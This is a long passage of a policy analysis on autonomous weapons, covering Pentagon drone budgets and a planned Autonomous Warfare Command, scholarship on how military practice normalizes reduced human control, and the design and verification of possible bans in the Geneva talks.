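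The timetable is in a one-page memo of 30 November 2026, which Vincent (2026) obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Its authors, Owen West and Max Strasiser, run the project to create the command. They set these dates:

- by 4 December 2026, direct the services on career fields for robotics;
- by 31 December, discuss the command's proposed powers with Congress;
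- by 7 January 2027, nominate a commander;
- by 1 October 2027, begin operating.

A new command of this rank needs legislation, but West and Strasiser wrote that the secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

The career fields may matter more than the money in the long run, because Congress can cut a budget line in one year, while soldiers who have chosen robotics as a profession will argue for it for twenty years. A four-star commander will also have a direct interest in the budget and easy access to the people who set it. This is the best-documented way American spending is creating an interest in continued use, though so far the interest is in drones generally and not specifically in letting them choose targets.

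### How much of the money is for autonomous targeting

The $74 billion covers aircraft, boats and vehicles that a person may steer the entire time, as well as equipment for shooting down drones. Neither that total nor the $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group includes a separate amount for software that selects and attacks targets.

Some projects are more clearly about targeting. On 9 January, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, issued an AI strategy that includes a project called Agent Network. Breaking Defense reported that the project is meant to develop semi-autonomous software for decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. But the description also mentions decision support, and if people still order the attacks, the software would be closer to Maven than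 to an autonomous weapon. Another project, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technology companies to try new ways of fighting with AI and against it. This could include autonomous attacks, but the public description is too vague to tell.

Budget size is also a poor measure of autonomy because the software can be cheap. The Ukrainian terminal-guidance module described earlier cost $50 to $100. At that price, fitting one to each of the nearly two million drones that Ukraine built in 2024 would have cost $100 million to $200 million. That is less than the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group's old budget, and under half of one percent of the new request. The price excludes much of what an American programme would need, such as testing and secure parts, and terminal guidance is not full autonomy. Even so, a government could put targeting software on most of its drones without a visible change in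 its budget, or spend billions on drones that people fly by hand.

The two kinds of spending are still connected. West and Strasiser gave the new command the aim of "winning the cost exchange", which means fighting with drones that cost less than what the enemy loses or uses up in stopping them. That takes many drones, and if each one needs its own pilot, it takes just as many pilots. A command that buys cheap drones in bulk will therefore probably want software that lets one person direct several. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* likewise treats masses of uncrewed systems as only one component of autonomous warfare, and argues that the American definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that selects targets and directs force.

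### Budgets and makers outside the United States

China's programme matters most to American planners, but its spending is among the hardest to measure because China publishes a total for defence and no separate figure for autonomous weapons. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Donald Trump wrote that competitors were using autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". He named no country or weapon. His claim may well be true of Russia, given the reports of a Russian drone that selects its own targets, but readers outside government can't tell what evidence it is based on.

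Russia classifies much of its military budget, so the drones with onboard recognition that it builds and fires at Ukraine are better evidence of its stake in autonomous weapons. If a country depends on such drones every day of a war, its budget understates how much it would lose from a limit on them.

Exports are easier to document in Israel and Türkiye. The Israeli state owns Israel Aerospace Industries, so it has a direct stake in the company's foreign sales, and Azerbaijan's arsenal in 2020 shows how valuable one customer can be. STM called the Kargu "combat proven" when it announced the drone's first export, so it evidently thought battlefield use would help sell it. Neither country's sales figures would show how much buyers paid for autonomy.

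Ukraine placed these orders out of military need, but they now support companies such as The Fourth Law and ZIR, whose products depend on automated guidance or recognition. If the war ends, these companies will need other customers, most obviously foreign armies that want equipment already tested against Russian jamming.

Elsewhere in Europe, Poland's WB Group makes the Warmate, whose wreckage was found in Libya. There is little public evidence about European makers, and a company's total drone sales would be a poor measure of how many of those drones could attack autonomously.

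### The spending and the talks side by side

The table lists American decisions alongside the talks, including Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days of 5 June 2026.

| Date | United States | Geneva talks |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | First version of Directive 3000.09 | Not yet begun; the first mandate came in 2013 |
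| 2018 | White paper on the humanitarian benefits of autonomy in weapons | Experts list four options, including a binding instrument |
| 2023 | Revised directive in January, Replicator in August | States ask in November for elements of an instrument |
| April 2026 | Request for about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | Last year of the three-year mandate |
| September 2026 | Deadline for the new directive on the 3rd, new command announced on the 30th | Experts agree on their elements on the 4th |
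| November 2026 | Memo on the new command on the 30th | Conference ends on the 21st with two more years for the experts |
| October 2027 | Command due to begin operating | Experts still in the first year of their new term |

Between the 2023 mandate and the 2026 conference, the Pentagon went from a $1 billion experiment to requesting more than fifty times that amount. The new command should be operating about a year before the experts have to finish. If the experts propose a binding limit in 2028, American officials will have to weigh it against a working organisation, which they did not have to do in 2023.

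This doesn't show that the spending shaped the American position, which came first. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government argued in the 2018 white paper, before Replicator or the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group existed, that automated targeting could hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. Spending may have hardened that position since. But armies also saw in Ukraine what cheap drones could do, which plausibly raised budgets and made governments warier of limits, even if neither change influenced the other.

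On 3 September 2026, the day the Pentagon's 90-day period ended, the chair in Geneva removed the paragraph on manufacturing and transferring unlawful systems. There is no known connection between the two events. The United States joined the consensus the next day despite the record budget request, though by then American and Russian objections had led to substantial cuts in the text.

Better evidence that investment led governments to refuse a binding limit would be a government that supported one, invested heavily and then changed its mind, or an internal paper in which officials cited a weapons programme as their reason for refusing. Budget dates show neither a change of position nor officials' reasons.

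### Whether the money also buys control

Investment can also pay for testing and better human control. Armies have their own reasons to want both, since a drone that selects targets badly may attack the soldiers who launched it. Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 update of Directive 3000.09, trusts the military to put reliability first, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

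The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires that commanders and operators be able to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service says this can mean deciding when, where and why to use a weapon, and that it does not mean manual control. Developers must test a system in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The system must complete its attack within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, or else stop or request the operator's input. If machine learning changes how the system operates, it must be tested again.

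For the weapons it covers, the directive adds two senior reviews to the ordinary legal one. Three top officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews in cases of "urgent military need". On paper, requiring a review before development is stricter than what states agreed in Geneva, where they dropped references to design and development from the final text.

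It is much harder to say what the reviews have achieved. Breaking Defense reported that, as of 2019, no weapon had been required to go through one. After the 2023 revision, Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the policy serious but inadequate to the risks. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report every year until the end of 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and to tell lawmakers about any waiver.

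A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June 2026 is the best recent support for the idea that control comes with investment. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, and that the same draft would write the directive's review process into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, which is the evidence investigators lacked in Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh. The Pentagon would also keep a register of failures and near misses.

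But the same Pentagon budget request that includes $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group proposes a two-thirds cut to the office that would judge the tests. Individual programmes also pay for tests, so total testing funds would not fall by two-thirds, but the cut does suggest that independent testing is not growing with the weapons. Even a well-funded office would struggle to keep up. Developers can sometimes retrain a model in less time than it takes to test the previous version, according to Wood and Hamilton (2026). Their paper, *Winning by the Rules*, proposes placing legal and military advisers inside companies so that review runs alongside development.

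The directive's future is unsettled. In his June memorandum, Trump asked for "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" to be removed, and also for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allies might then restrict American access to their bases. Gallego (2026) also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had anyone working on civilian harm. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them. A narrower definition could exempt a weapon from senior review without any change to the review itself.

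The deadline passed on 3 September. Wood and Hamilton still treated the 2023 version as current on 23 September, and no replacement was public by early December. By law, Hegseth has 30 days to notify the defence committees of any change and explain it.

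## How repeated use turns into an accepted standard

A large drone budget gives a government reasons to keep its weapons, but it doesn't explain why others accept what those weapons do. Since 2018 the political scientist Ingvild Bode and several colleagues have argued that armies create this acceptance by designing and using the weapons, long before diplomats discuss them. This is usually called normalization, meaning that a practice comes to seem acceptable because it is common.

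Writers on autonomous weapons often treat evidence that the weapons have spread as proof that people now judge their use by a different standard. The spread of a weapon is fairly easy to observe, but a change in the standard is much harder to show.

### Norms, treaties and customary law

A norm is a shared standard of appropriate conduct. It may be unwritten, and it need not be good. Interviewed in *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* (Ruigrok, 2026), Bode gives the example of slavery, which was once a norm because the people who practised it thought it appropriate.

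A treaty binds the states that join it. Customary international law binds states without a treaty, but repetition alone does not create it. The International Law Commission's *Identification of customary international law* (2018), a set of conclusions by the UN's legal experts, requires a general practice that states accept as law. Many governments send condolences when a foreign leader dies, for example, but none believes the law requires it, so there is no customary rule. Custom matters for weapons because it applies to states outside the treaties. Türkiye never joined Additional Protocol I, but customary law still requires its forces to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

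The automatic guns that defend warships are the autonomous weapons closest to being accepted by custom, because navies have operated them openly for decades. Autonomous attacks on soldiers and vehicles are far from being accepted in this way. The known cases are a probable Ukrainian test and disputed reports about Libya and a Russian drone. Neither Türkiye nor Ukraine has claimed a legal right to make such attacks.

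Custom would also favor supporters of autonomous weapons over opponents. American policy already allows these weapons on certain conditions, so the United States does not need a new custom before using them. Opponents would need a new custom if they wanted a ban without a treaty, and it would form only if most states refrained from autonomous attacks because they believed the law required it. Every attack that a government openly defended would weaken the case that such a custom existed.

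### How practice could set a standard before any debate

Most scholars of norms have studied public argument. In their account, campaigners persuade some governments that a weapon is wrong, those governments persuade others, and a rule follows. *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (Bode and Huelss, 2018) argues that this account starts too late, because by then engineers and soldiers have been making decisions about the weapon for years.

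The designers of a weapon must decide matters that no treaty has addressed, such as how long an operator gets to approve a target and what appears on the screen meanwhile. *Prospects for the global governance of autonomous weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) describes one such decision. A target profile is the set of sensor readings that software treats as a target, such as a certain weight, sound or radar signature. A broad profile misses fewer real targets but includes more objects that nobody meant to hit. Someone at the manufacturer chooses the balance between these two errors, and people outside the company may never learn of it.

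Training then turns these choices into routine. An officer may accept a shortcut because it works, and later officers accept it because that is how the unit does the job. Bode and Huelss call the resulting standards procedural norms, which concern what is useful inside an organisation, such as speed, obedience and survival. They distinguish these from fundamental norms, which concern what is morally right, such as respect for human rights.

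Bode and Huelss argue that procedures can shape fundamental norms, not only put them into effect as scholars usually assume. If a government requires "appropriate human judgment" over every attack, the phrase has little content until an army decides, say, that ten seconds and a coloured box on a screen are enough. Once thousands of operators have trained this way, ten seconds is what appropriate judgment means in that army, even though nobody argued for it in public.

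The standard has to spread beyond one army to become an international norm. Rivals may copy it because they fear being slower. The public may accept it for other reasons, such as fewer deaths among its own soldiers. Bode and Huelss use American drone strikes as their example, and cite a 2013 poll in which 75 percent of American voters approved of strikes on people and other targets deemed a threat to the United States. They conclude that such practices make a binding rule harder to agree on, because the rule would have to undo what armies already regard as normal.

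This last step is the least secure part of the theory. In 2018 it rested mainly on the comparison with remotely piloted drones, and Bode's later work made that comparison look less settled. *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices* (Bode 2023) names only eight states that regularly carry out targeted killings, meaning planned killings of selected individuals who are not in custody. Many other states have said nothing, and lawyers disagree on whether silence amounts to consent. The American killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in 2020 was controversial, which suggests that the norm against assassinating state officials had survived, even though nearly two decades of strikes had apparently gone a long way toward normalizing the killing of suspected terrorists.

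### Air defence as the earlier precedent

Air defence has a longer record. From the 1960s, designers worried that human crews were too slow to stop low-flying anti-ship missiles, so they automated more and more of the work. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) lists several of the resulting systems, including the American Phalanx and the Russian AK-630M, which are ship-mounted guns with fully automatic tracking and targeting. In the French Crotale, software detects and tracks targets, and the operator has limited time to override its choice of sensor. By one estimate, 89 states operate air defence systems of some kind.

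*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues 28 air defence systems and examines disasters involving them, including the shooting down of three airliners (Iran Air 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines MH17 in 2014 and Ukraine International 752 in 2020) and two friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The operators of such systems had changed from active controllers into supervisors. They might have nothing useful to do for a long time and then only seconds to decide, with little idea how the software had reached its answer. In the interview with Ruigrok, Bode says the time can be as short as ten seconds and doubts that anyone can independently verify a target that quickly.

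These working conditions amount to a norm only if people regard them as acceptable. Bode (2023), in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, looks for evidence of this in the Geneva talks, which Bode observed first-hand from 2017 to 2021. Participants mostly ignored existing systems, distanced themselves from them or praised them, rather than scrutinising them. Some treated autonomous weapons as purely a future problem, while others held up weapons already in service as the gold standard of human control. The praise is the most telling evidence, because a delegate who offers a system with a ten-second veto as a model of control has, perhaps without noticing, accepted ten seconds as enough.

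The praise may have other explanations, since a state that owns such systems has good reason to protect them from a ban, whatever its standards are. The air defence study is limited because it looks at disasters, which are better documented because people talk more openly after a failure. These cases can't show how often operators make good decisions when they have only a few seconds, or that crews with less automation would have done better.

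A standard from air defence also may not carry over to other weapons. An incoming missile leaves almost no time for deliberation and is clearly a military object, so a government could accept an automatic gun on a frigate and reject a drone that searches a town for soldiers without contradicting itself. Bode and Watts stress that air defence systems protect a fixed place or a ship, whereas loitering munitions move around and may come down among civilians.

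The claim that automation lowered the standard of human control depends on what the standard was before. Bode finds no provision in humanitarian law that says weapons must remain under human control, and places the requirement in the "spirit" of the law instead. For generations, landmines have exploded under people without anyone making a decision at that moment. The air defence record shows fairly convincingly that operators lost understanding and time as their systems changed, but not that states had agreed on how much understanding or time an operator should have.

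The talks have also moved on since Bode's fieldwork. The characterization that states agreed in September 2026 covers the decades-old Harpy, so autonomous weapons are no longer only a future problem in the Group's own text. But states can agree that an old weapon falls under the definition without examining how people use it, and Bode's criticism on that point still seems fair.

### What a catalogue of 24 loitering munitions shows

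Bode and Watts's study of loitering munitions, cited earlier on Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh, also contains the most systematic evidence for the theory. They catalogued 24 models that at least 16 states had acquired by April 2023 and recorded what each model could attack, what its software could do and what role its maker gave the operator.

| Feature, according to makers and other open sources | Models out of 24 |
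|---|---|
| Some autonomous or automated navigation | 24 |
| Advertised for use in populated areas | 18 |
| Able to carry a fragmentation warhead for use against people | 14 |
| Some form of target recognition | at least 8 |

How the weapons have changed over time matters more for normalization than the totals. The earliest models, such as the Harpy, were large and attacked radars. Since the early 2010s, makers have increasingly offered small munitions that one soldier can carry and fire at people or light vehicles. Of the 24 models the researchers list, only three are mainly for attacking radars, while nine are mainly for armour and twelve for soldiers and unarmoured vehicles. This is good evidence that the market has moved toward targets that are harder for software to recognise.

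The catalogue is weaker evidence about autonomous attacks. Navigation is the only autonomous function that all 24 share, and it does not affect who selects the target. Target recognition is more relevant, but it is also a poor measure. The eight models with recognition software do not include the Harpy, the clearest example of an autonomous weapon in the catalogue. A munition can also recognise a truck and still wait for an operator to approve the attack.

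Some later summaries overstate these figures. In 2023 Bode and Watts wrote both that "some" and that "many" loitering munitions in service appear to have a latent capability to attack on their own. By 2025 Bode was writing that "most" do. The catalogue's count is eight of 24, or a third, and even adding the Harpy does not support "most" unless one also counts makers' vaguer hints about what their products could do.

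Bode and Watts relied where they could on brochures and statements from manufacturers and defence ministries, and filled gaps with press reports, other catalogues and social media. For some weapons, including two Taiwanese models, very little technical information is public. The sample also includes weapons that had become famous in recent wars, so the proportion that can carry anti-personnel warheads, 14 out of 24, can't be generalised to all loitering munitions. Bode and Watts also say they do not know whether armies use the autonomous functions in practice.

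In 2023, Bode and Watts found that most makers advertise a human in the loop, and that a majority of the models reportedly let the operator call off a strike. The Australian firm DefendTex promised that its munition would never attack without a person's authorisation. Bode and Watts concluded that direct human control over targeting was "a widely accepted principle", and urged states to affirm and strengthen it. Two of the researchers most worried about normalization therefore thought that the older standard was still in place, at least in public.

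### What would show that a standard had fallen

This argument risks becoming circular. If every repeated practice counts as a norm, then more autonomous attacks will always prove that the norm has changed, and no observation could count against the theory. Bode avoids the extreme version by accepting that not every practice creates or changes a norm, but researchers then need evidence of the norm other than the practice itself.

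Reactions to a breach can help show whether a standard still holds. Many drivers exceed the speed limit, but when the police stop them, they usually offer an excuse and rarely claim that the limit doesn't exist. Denials and excuses from armies would likewise suggest that the standard against autonomous killings survives. If armies began to defend these killings as ordinary, and their allies raised no objection, that would be strong evidence that the standard had fallen.

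The debate tends to treat two standards as one, though they could easily change at different speeds. The first is that a person should approve each attack. The second is that this person should have enough knowledge and time to judge the attack before approving it.

| What to look for | Sign that the standard has fallen | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a report of autonomous killing | The user defends it as normal | STM and the Turkish government denied the Libyan report |
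| National rules on approval | A government repeals or ignores them | Ukraine kept its ban, but officials have discussed relaxing it |
| Sales material | Makers advertise attacks without approval | Most makers stress approval, though some also advertise "autonomous" attack modes |
| Time for each approval | Manuals or commanders accept a few seconds | As little as ten seconds in air defence; about twenty in Gaza, according to one officer |

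The first three rows concern approval itself, and on the whole they suggest that this standard still has some force. STM changed its description of the Kargu-2 after the UN report, which would have been pointless if customers and governments no longer cared who chose the target. Denials are easy to make, though, and Türkiye also had an arms embargo to worry about. A denial shows what the speaker expects others to condemn, but very little about what the speaker's forces do.

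Restraint is better evidence of a norm when it means giving up an advantage. Ukraine's rule that people must approve attacks seems to meet that condition, although the poor results of the "Terminator" test suggest that Ukraine may be giving up little. The rule would be better evidence in a year or two if autonomous drones became clearly more effective than piloted ones and the government still refused to let them attack alone.

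Armies also have reasons to keep people in charge. Bode and Huelss point out that military organisations are built around control, and that the United States cancelled several autonomous weapons programmes after spending heavily on them. They quote a 2007 study that found "a cultural disinclination to turn attack decisions over to software algorithms". This reluctance is also a procedural norm, and it works against autonomy, so the theory alone does not predict whether practice will lead to more autonomy or less. Part of the reluctance may have been distrust of poor software, and that distrust would fade as the software improved.

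Secrecy further weakens the case that autonomous attacks are becoming normal. Other governments can't accept or protest an attack they have never heard of, so the Ukrainian test could not have set a public precedent in the two years or so before anyone mentioned it. Its disclosure in 2026 was more significant, because Kokhanovskyy, the drone maker who revealed it, evidently did not expect to lose business by doing so. But he also described the test as a one-off, which sounds more like an exception than a routine.

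Bode would answer that hidden practice matters because it changes what engineers and crews consider normal, whatever the public thinks. This is plausible but hard to check. Bode's team attends UN meetings, talks privately with officials and compares military products with similar civilian ones, but it can't watch exercises in Russia or China, so claims about what soldiers there consider acceptable are largely inference.

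The second standard, on the quality of approval, looks much weaker. Bode's 2025 paper extends the argument from weapons to AI decision-support systems and concludes that states now appear to treat reduced human control as appropriate, though nobody intended this. The testimony from Gaza fits this well, because the officers said the army allowed their quick checks, and nominal approval was the accepted way of working in their units.

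In public, however, the Israeli military still insists on independent examination of every target, and it has not argued that twenty seconds is enough. The practice seems to have changed what was normal in part of the army, but not the standard the army claims to follow. Bode describes two possibilities for the law as a whole. The legal rules may stay formally intact but lose their importance as practice develops alongside them, or practice may eventually change how lawyers read the rules. The Israeli case looks more like the first so far.

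American policy doesn't fit either standard neatly. An American autonomous attack could comply fully with the Pentagon's directive, and the United States never promised to have a person approve every attack. But the direction of its policy has changed. Bode told Ruigrok that the United States moved from scepticism about regulation to support for voluntary principles under President Joe Biden, and has since turned back towards deregulation and put pressure on companies that limit military use of their technology. This open political argument may shift the standard more than years of quiet practice.

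### Whether control can come before the launch

Nearly all of this research assumes that a person who does less at the moment of attack has less control. Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, disputes this, arguing that armies can permissibly use weapons that select and engage targets with no human input at the time, if the people who deploy them set limits on the operation and targets beforehand. Those people then remain responsible. On this view, much of what Bode describes as erosion is only a change in when people exercise control.

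Wood's objection is strong where conditions are predictable. A commander who sends a radar-hunting munition over open sea for twenty minutes may control its effects better than a tired operator who approves targets from a screen. The objection is much weaker on a supply road that civilian vans also use, because the commander would have to know before launch who will be driving there an hour later. The catalogue shows makers moving towards small anti-personnel munitions and use in cities, so unpredictable conditions are becoming more relevant than predictable ones.

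Bode also thinks that many of the decisive choices are made during design, and that there are limits to what anyone can change once a weapon is in use. Bode's 2025 paper recommends that governments state what they want the person in the loop to achieve. Possible aims include keeping someone accountable, catching the software's errors, stopping the weapon in an emergency, slowing decisions down and protecting human dignity. An operator with ten seconds to decide can be held responsible, and can perhaps stop an obviously wrong attack, but will catch few of the errors that require checking a second source of information.

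## Which kinds of ban became harder, and which did not

If armies come to see autonomous weapons as normal, some bans would become much harder to achieve than others. A ban on owning the weapons would now take away equipment that soldiers rely on. Armies could keep most of that equipment under a ban on letting the weapons attack people, which the evidence so far suggests they have rarely done. Writers who call a ban impossible, or more urgent than ever, often don't say which ban they mean.

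### Three proposals

Campaigners first sought the broadest ban. Stop Killer Robots' *Support grows for new international law on killer robots* (2017) called for a protocol by the end of 2019 that "bans the development, production, and use of fully autonomous weapons". Under such a protocol, a state could not own one of these weapons even if it always kept a person in charge of it.

A narrower ban would cover only attacks on people. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, whether by design or only in practice. Stop Killer Robots also wants this ban, but acknowledged in August 2026 that the expert group in Geneva was not discussing it.

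The Geneva talks have followed a two-tier approach that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. When Bode and Watts described this approach in 2023, the prohibitions were meant for weapons that can operate without human control. In December 2025 the approach was still called two-tier, but the draft prohibited little beyond what humanitarian law already forbids.

Human Rights Watch (2022) proposed a treaty combining these ideas. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control and those that target people, and regulate all others. This proposal was already narrower than the 2017 demand, and it dates from November 2022, years before AI-guided drones came into mass use in Ukraine. Mass use therefore can't explain why Human Rights Watch, one of the leading groups in the campaign, stopped asking for a total ban.

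Governments divide along similar lines. The Lieber Institute's *The Future of Warfare* (2025) sorts them into traditionalists, who think existing law is enough; prohibitionists, who want a full ban; and dualists, who want to ban some uses and regulate others.

### What a workable ban needs

Four questions help compare the proposals. Can states define what they are banning? Can anyone detect a breach? Will the armies that use these weapons accept the rule? If they refuse, would a treaty among the other states still do any good?

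A treaty can still work despite weak detection if every army is content with its rules, because few will cheat. But weak detection also makes armies less willing to accept such rules, since each expects its rivals to break them.

States are in a better position on definition than at any time since the talks began, because 128 of them now share a description of autonomous weapons. But that description creates a new difficulty for a ban on owning them. It covers weapons that can operate autonomously even if that capability is not used, so it includes the Harpy, probably the automatic guns on warships, and possibly thousands of drones whose crews still approve every strike. States would have to negotiate exceptions for the weapons they meant to keep, and each exception would lead to requests for more.

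A ban on attacking people raises a different problem, because a drone that destroys a truck usually kills the driver. If the treaty covered only software that targets people, a drone that targets trucks would remain legal. Türk's phrase "in practice" might cover that drone, but then the ban would extend to most attacks on vehicles. The narrower ban is easier to write. The Ukrainian ZIR module recognises infantry as well as tanks and trucks, and its maker could comply by removing infantry from the targets it recognises.

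The rules on human control are the vague part of the two-tier approach, because every army can decide for itself what control suits the context. States have also put off sorting weapons into the two tiers. Julien Thoni, the Swiss diplomat who presided over the November conference, told AFP that states should settle in the next two years which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones they can merely regulate (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

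### How a drone changes category

A first-person-view drone that a pilot steers by hand is not an autonomous weapon. Adding a terminal-guidance module doesn't make it one as long as the pilot still picks the target. If someone then loads recognition software and a search zone, the drone can find and attack a target alone, and it meets the Geneva definition. The frame, camera and warhead are the same throughout. The last change may involve no new hardware, and the crew can reverse it before the next flight.

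The problem extends beyond improvised drones. Bode and Watts quote Wahid Nawabi, head of the American company AeroVironment, on its Switchblade loitering munitions: "The technology to achieve a fully autonomous mission with Switchblade pretty much exists today."

The word "capable" doesn't fully solve this. A drone with the software installed but switched off is clearly capable of attacking alone. It is less clear how to treat a drone that would need an extra module to do so. Counting every drone that could accept the module would cover a large share of the small drones in Ukraine, including many that pilots fly by hand, but excluding them would let an army comply by storing the modules separately.

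Inspectors can count large missiles because an army needs months to build more and has trouble hiding them. They could also check a random sample of drones for forbidden software, but the result would describe the stock only on the day of the visit. If 100 of an army's 10,000 drones carried the software, inspectors who examined n drones would find at least one of the 100 with a probability of roughly 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 63 percent for 100 drones and 95 percent for 300. Even if they examined all 10,000, they would miss software that the army loaded a week later.

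Armies would also have good reasons to keep inspectors out of the software. Anyone who knows how a drone recognises an aircraft can work out how to disguise the aircraft. A PIN like the one on the VGI-9, meant to keep out an enemy who captures the drone, could also keep out an investigator.

In wartime, captured drones partly make up for the lack of inspections. They are more useful for checking a ban on ownership than a ban on certain uses, because they can show what a drone was able to do but not how its crew used it. Admissions are also rare. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2026), from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, observes that states and companies seem unwilling to say whether the best-known cases involved fully autonomous weapons.

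Breaches of a ban on owning autonomous weapons would be much harder to detect now than when the talks began. In 2013 the clearest example of such a weapon was the Harpy, a distinctive aircraft from one manufacturer. According to Bode and Watts, nearly 24 states produced loitering munitions by mid-2022, up from fewer than ten in 2017. Since then, cheap modules have let small workshops convert drones that no arms inspector would have listed into autonomous weapons. The change has been smaller for bans on particular uses, mainly because investigators could hardly check compliance with them to begin with.

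### Logs and technical reviews

The most direct way to check how a crew used a weapon is to make the weapon keep a log, as the US Senate committee's draft defence bill would require. But a munition that explodes destroys any log stored on board, and it can't transmit the log if jamming has cut the link, which is often why the crew wanted autonomy.

A log at the control station would survive. Before each launch it could record the software version, the classes of target, the search area, the time limit and the name of the person who authorised the flight. It would show whether the crew had allowed the drone to choose its own targets and whether people were among the permitted classes, but not what the drone hit. It could also show whether the crew had set the limits on area and duration that the two-tier approach calls for.

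The attacker would still hold the log. To make later edits detectable, an army could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each log file on the day the file was created. The fingerprint is a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file, so investigators could check the log against it after an incident. This check would not catch a crew that flew an unlogged drone or entered false settings from the start.

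The Geneva text now gives little support to such checks. Human Rights Watch noted that the terms states cut in September 2026 included traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its result. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) had welcomed a paragraph in the March draft on helping users understand how a system works. Such measures would make an operator's approval better informed but would do little to help an outside investigator.

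Technical reviews would take place earlier, before an army fields a weapon. States already review new weapons for legality, but each state reviews its own and seldom publishes the result. A review also applies only to the version tested. A treaty could require a new review after any update that changes how a weapon selects targets, but reviewers would struggle to keep up.

Engineers could ease that burden by separating the limits from the recognition software. A small, fixed program could block any attack after twenty minutes or outside a set area. Updates to the recognition software would not change this program, so reviewers could examine it thoroughly once. The timer would work under jamming, but the area limit would be less dependable because a drone that has lost satellite navigation may not know where it is.

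The easiest safeguard to test would be a lock that blocks any attack without a live signal from an operator. But it would also disable the drone whenever an enemy jammed the link, so the armies that most need these weapons would be the least likely to accept it.

### Where the users stood in November 2026

The United States, Russia and Israel opposed a binding treaty. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, told Newsweek that they were among about a dozen states that did. As a campaigner, she has an interest in making the opposition look small, but other accounts agree on who led it. AFP described countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, as reluctant to restrict themselves, and the Ukrainian agency UNN named all three governments when it reported that limits had been blocked.

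None of the three used its veto to end the talks, but they accepted a mandate that left the legal form open. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official giving a personal view, says Russia insisted on dropping the words "prohibitions and restrictions". If his account is right, Russia objected even to naming the two tiers, so we can't assume the users have already accepted the two-tier approach.

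Ukraine's position is harder to establish. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the country officially fields no systems that can select and engage targets without human involvement, takes part in the Geneva talks and has supported UN resolutions on the subject. It was not among the 42 states that said they were ready to negotiate in September 2025, and news reports from the November 2026 conference do not place it in either camp.

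Ukraine's official claim is also hard to reconcile with the definition that it and the other parties accepted in September. If Janes describes the Hornet correctly, Ukraine uses thousands of weapons that meet the definition, even if a person approves every strike. An ownership ban would force Ukraine to give these up in the middle of a war. It would lose far less under a ban on autonomous attacks on people, since it says it already forbids them. It might well accept such a ban, though probably only if Russia did too.

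Türkiye and Azerbaijan were not among the 42 either. Türkiye's reservation about the September 2026 text suggests that the country would resist strict rules on human control.

Some states have backed negotiations despite having declared a military interest in autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025). *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, published by the British disarmament group Article 36, lists the 42 states that backed negotiations. They include Pakistan and 16 NATO members, although Article 36 counts only 14 from NATO. Britain did not join them, despite calling the convention its preferred forum, and neither did Poland, home of the company that makes the Warmate.

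France and Germany could support the draft without giving up any drones, because it would restrict how they use autonomous weapons but leave most of them legal to own. Their support is good evidence that a country can invest in its military and still accept some limits, but it doesn't show that either country would accept a ban on owning these weapons.

### A treaty without the main users

States that want rules can start negotiating without unanimity. Stop Killer Robots explains that under Article 8 of the convention, one or more states can send the UN Secretary-General a written proposal for a new protocol. If a majority of the parties (at least 65) agree, the Secretary-General convenes a conference open to all states. By September 2026, 70 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the Geneva text, though some of them might still refuse to go ahead if the United States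 or Russia objected. Rauf expects supporters to consider a process outside the convention if the next two years produce nothing meaningful.

A treaty among willing states could still have practical effects. If it banned transfers, companies in those states could not supply a Russian or American programme with targeting software. Makers elsewhere would also lose customers in those states, which matters to a firm such as STM that has just sold the Kargu to a European country. A member state's army might also refuse to join an operation in which an ally used forbidden weapons.

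These effects are weaker for an ownership ban than they would have been ten years ago, because the main users now build their own drones and the modules are cheap. They would be strongest for a ban on attacking people, because that rule is simple enough that the public would remember it and a government would be embarrassed to break it. A two-tier treaty in its present form would change little unless the main users joined, because most of the states that did join would be promising to do what the law already requires.

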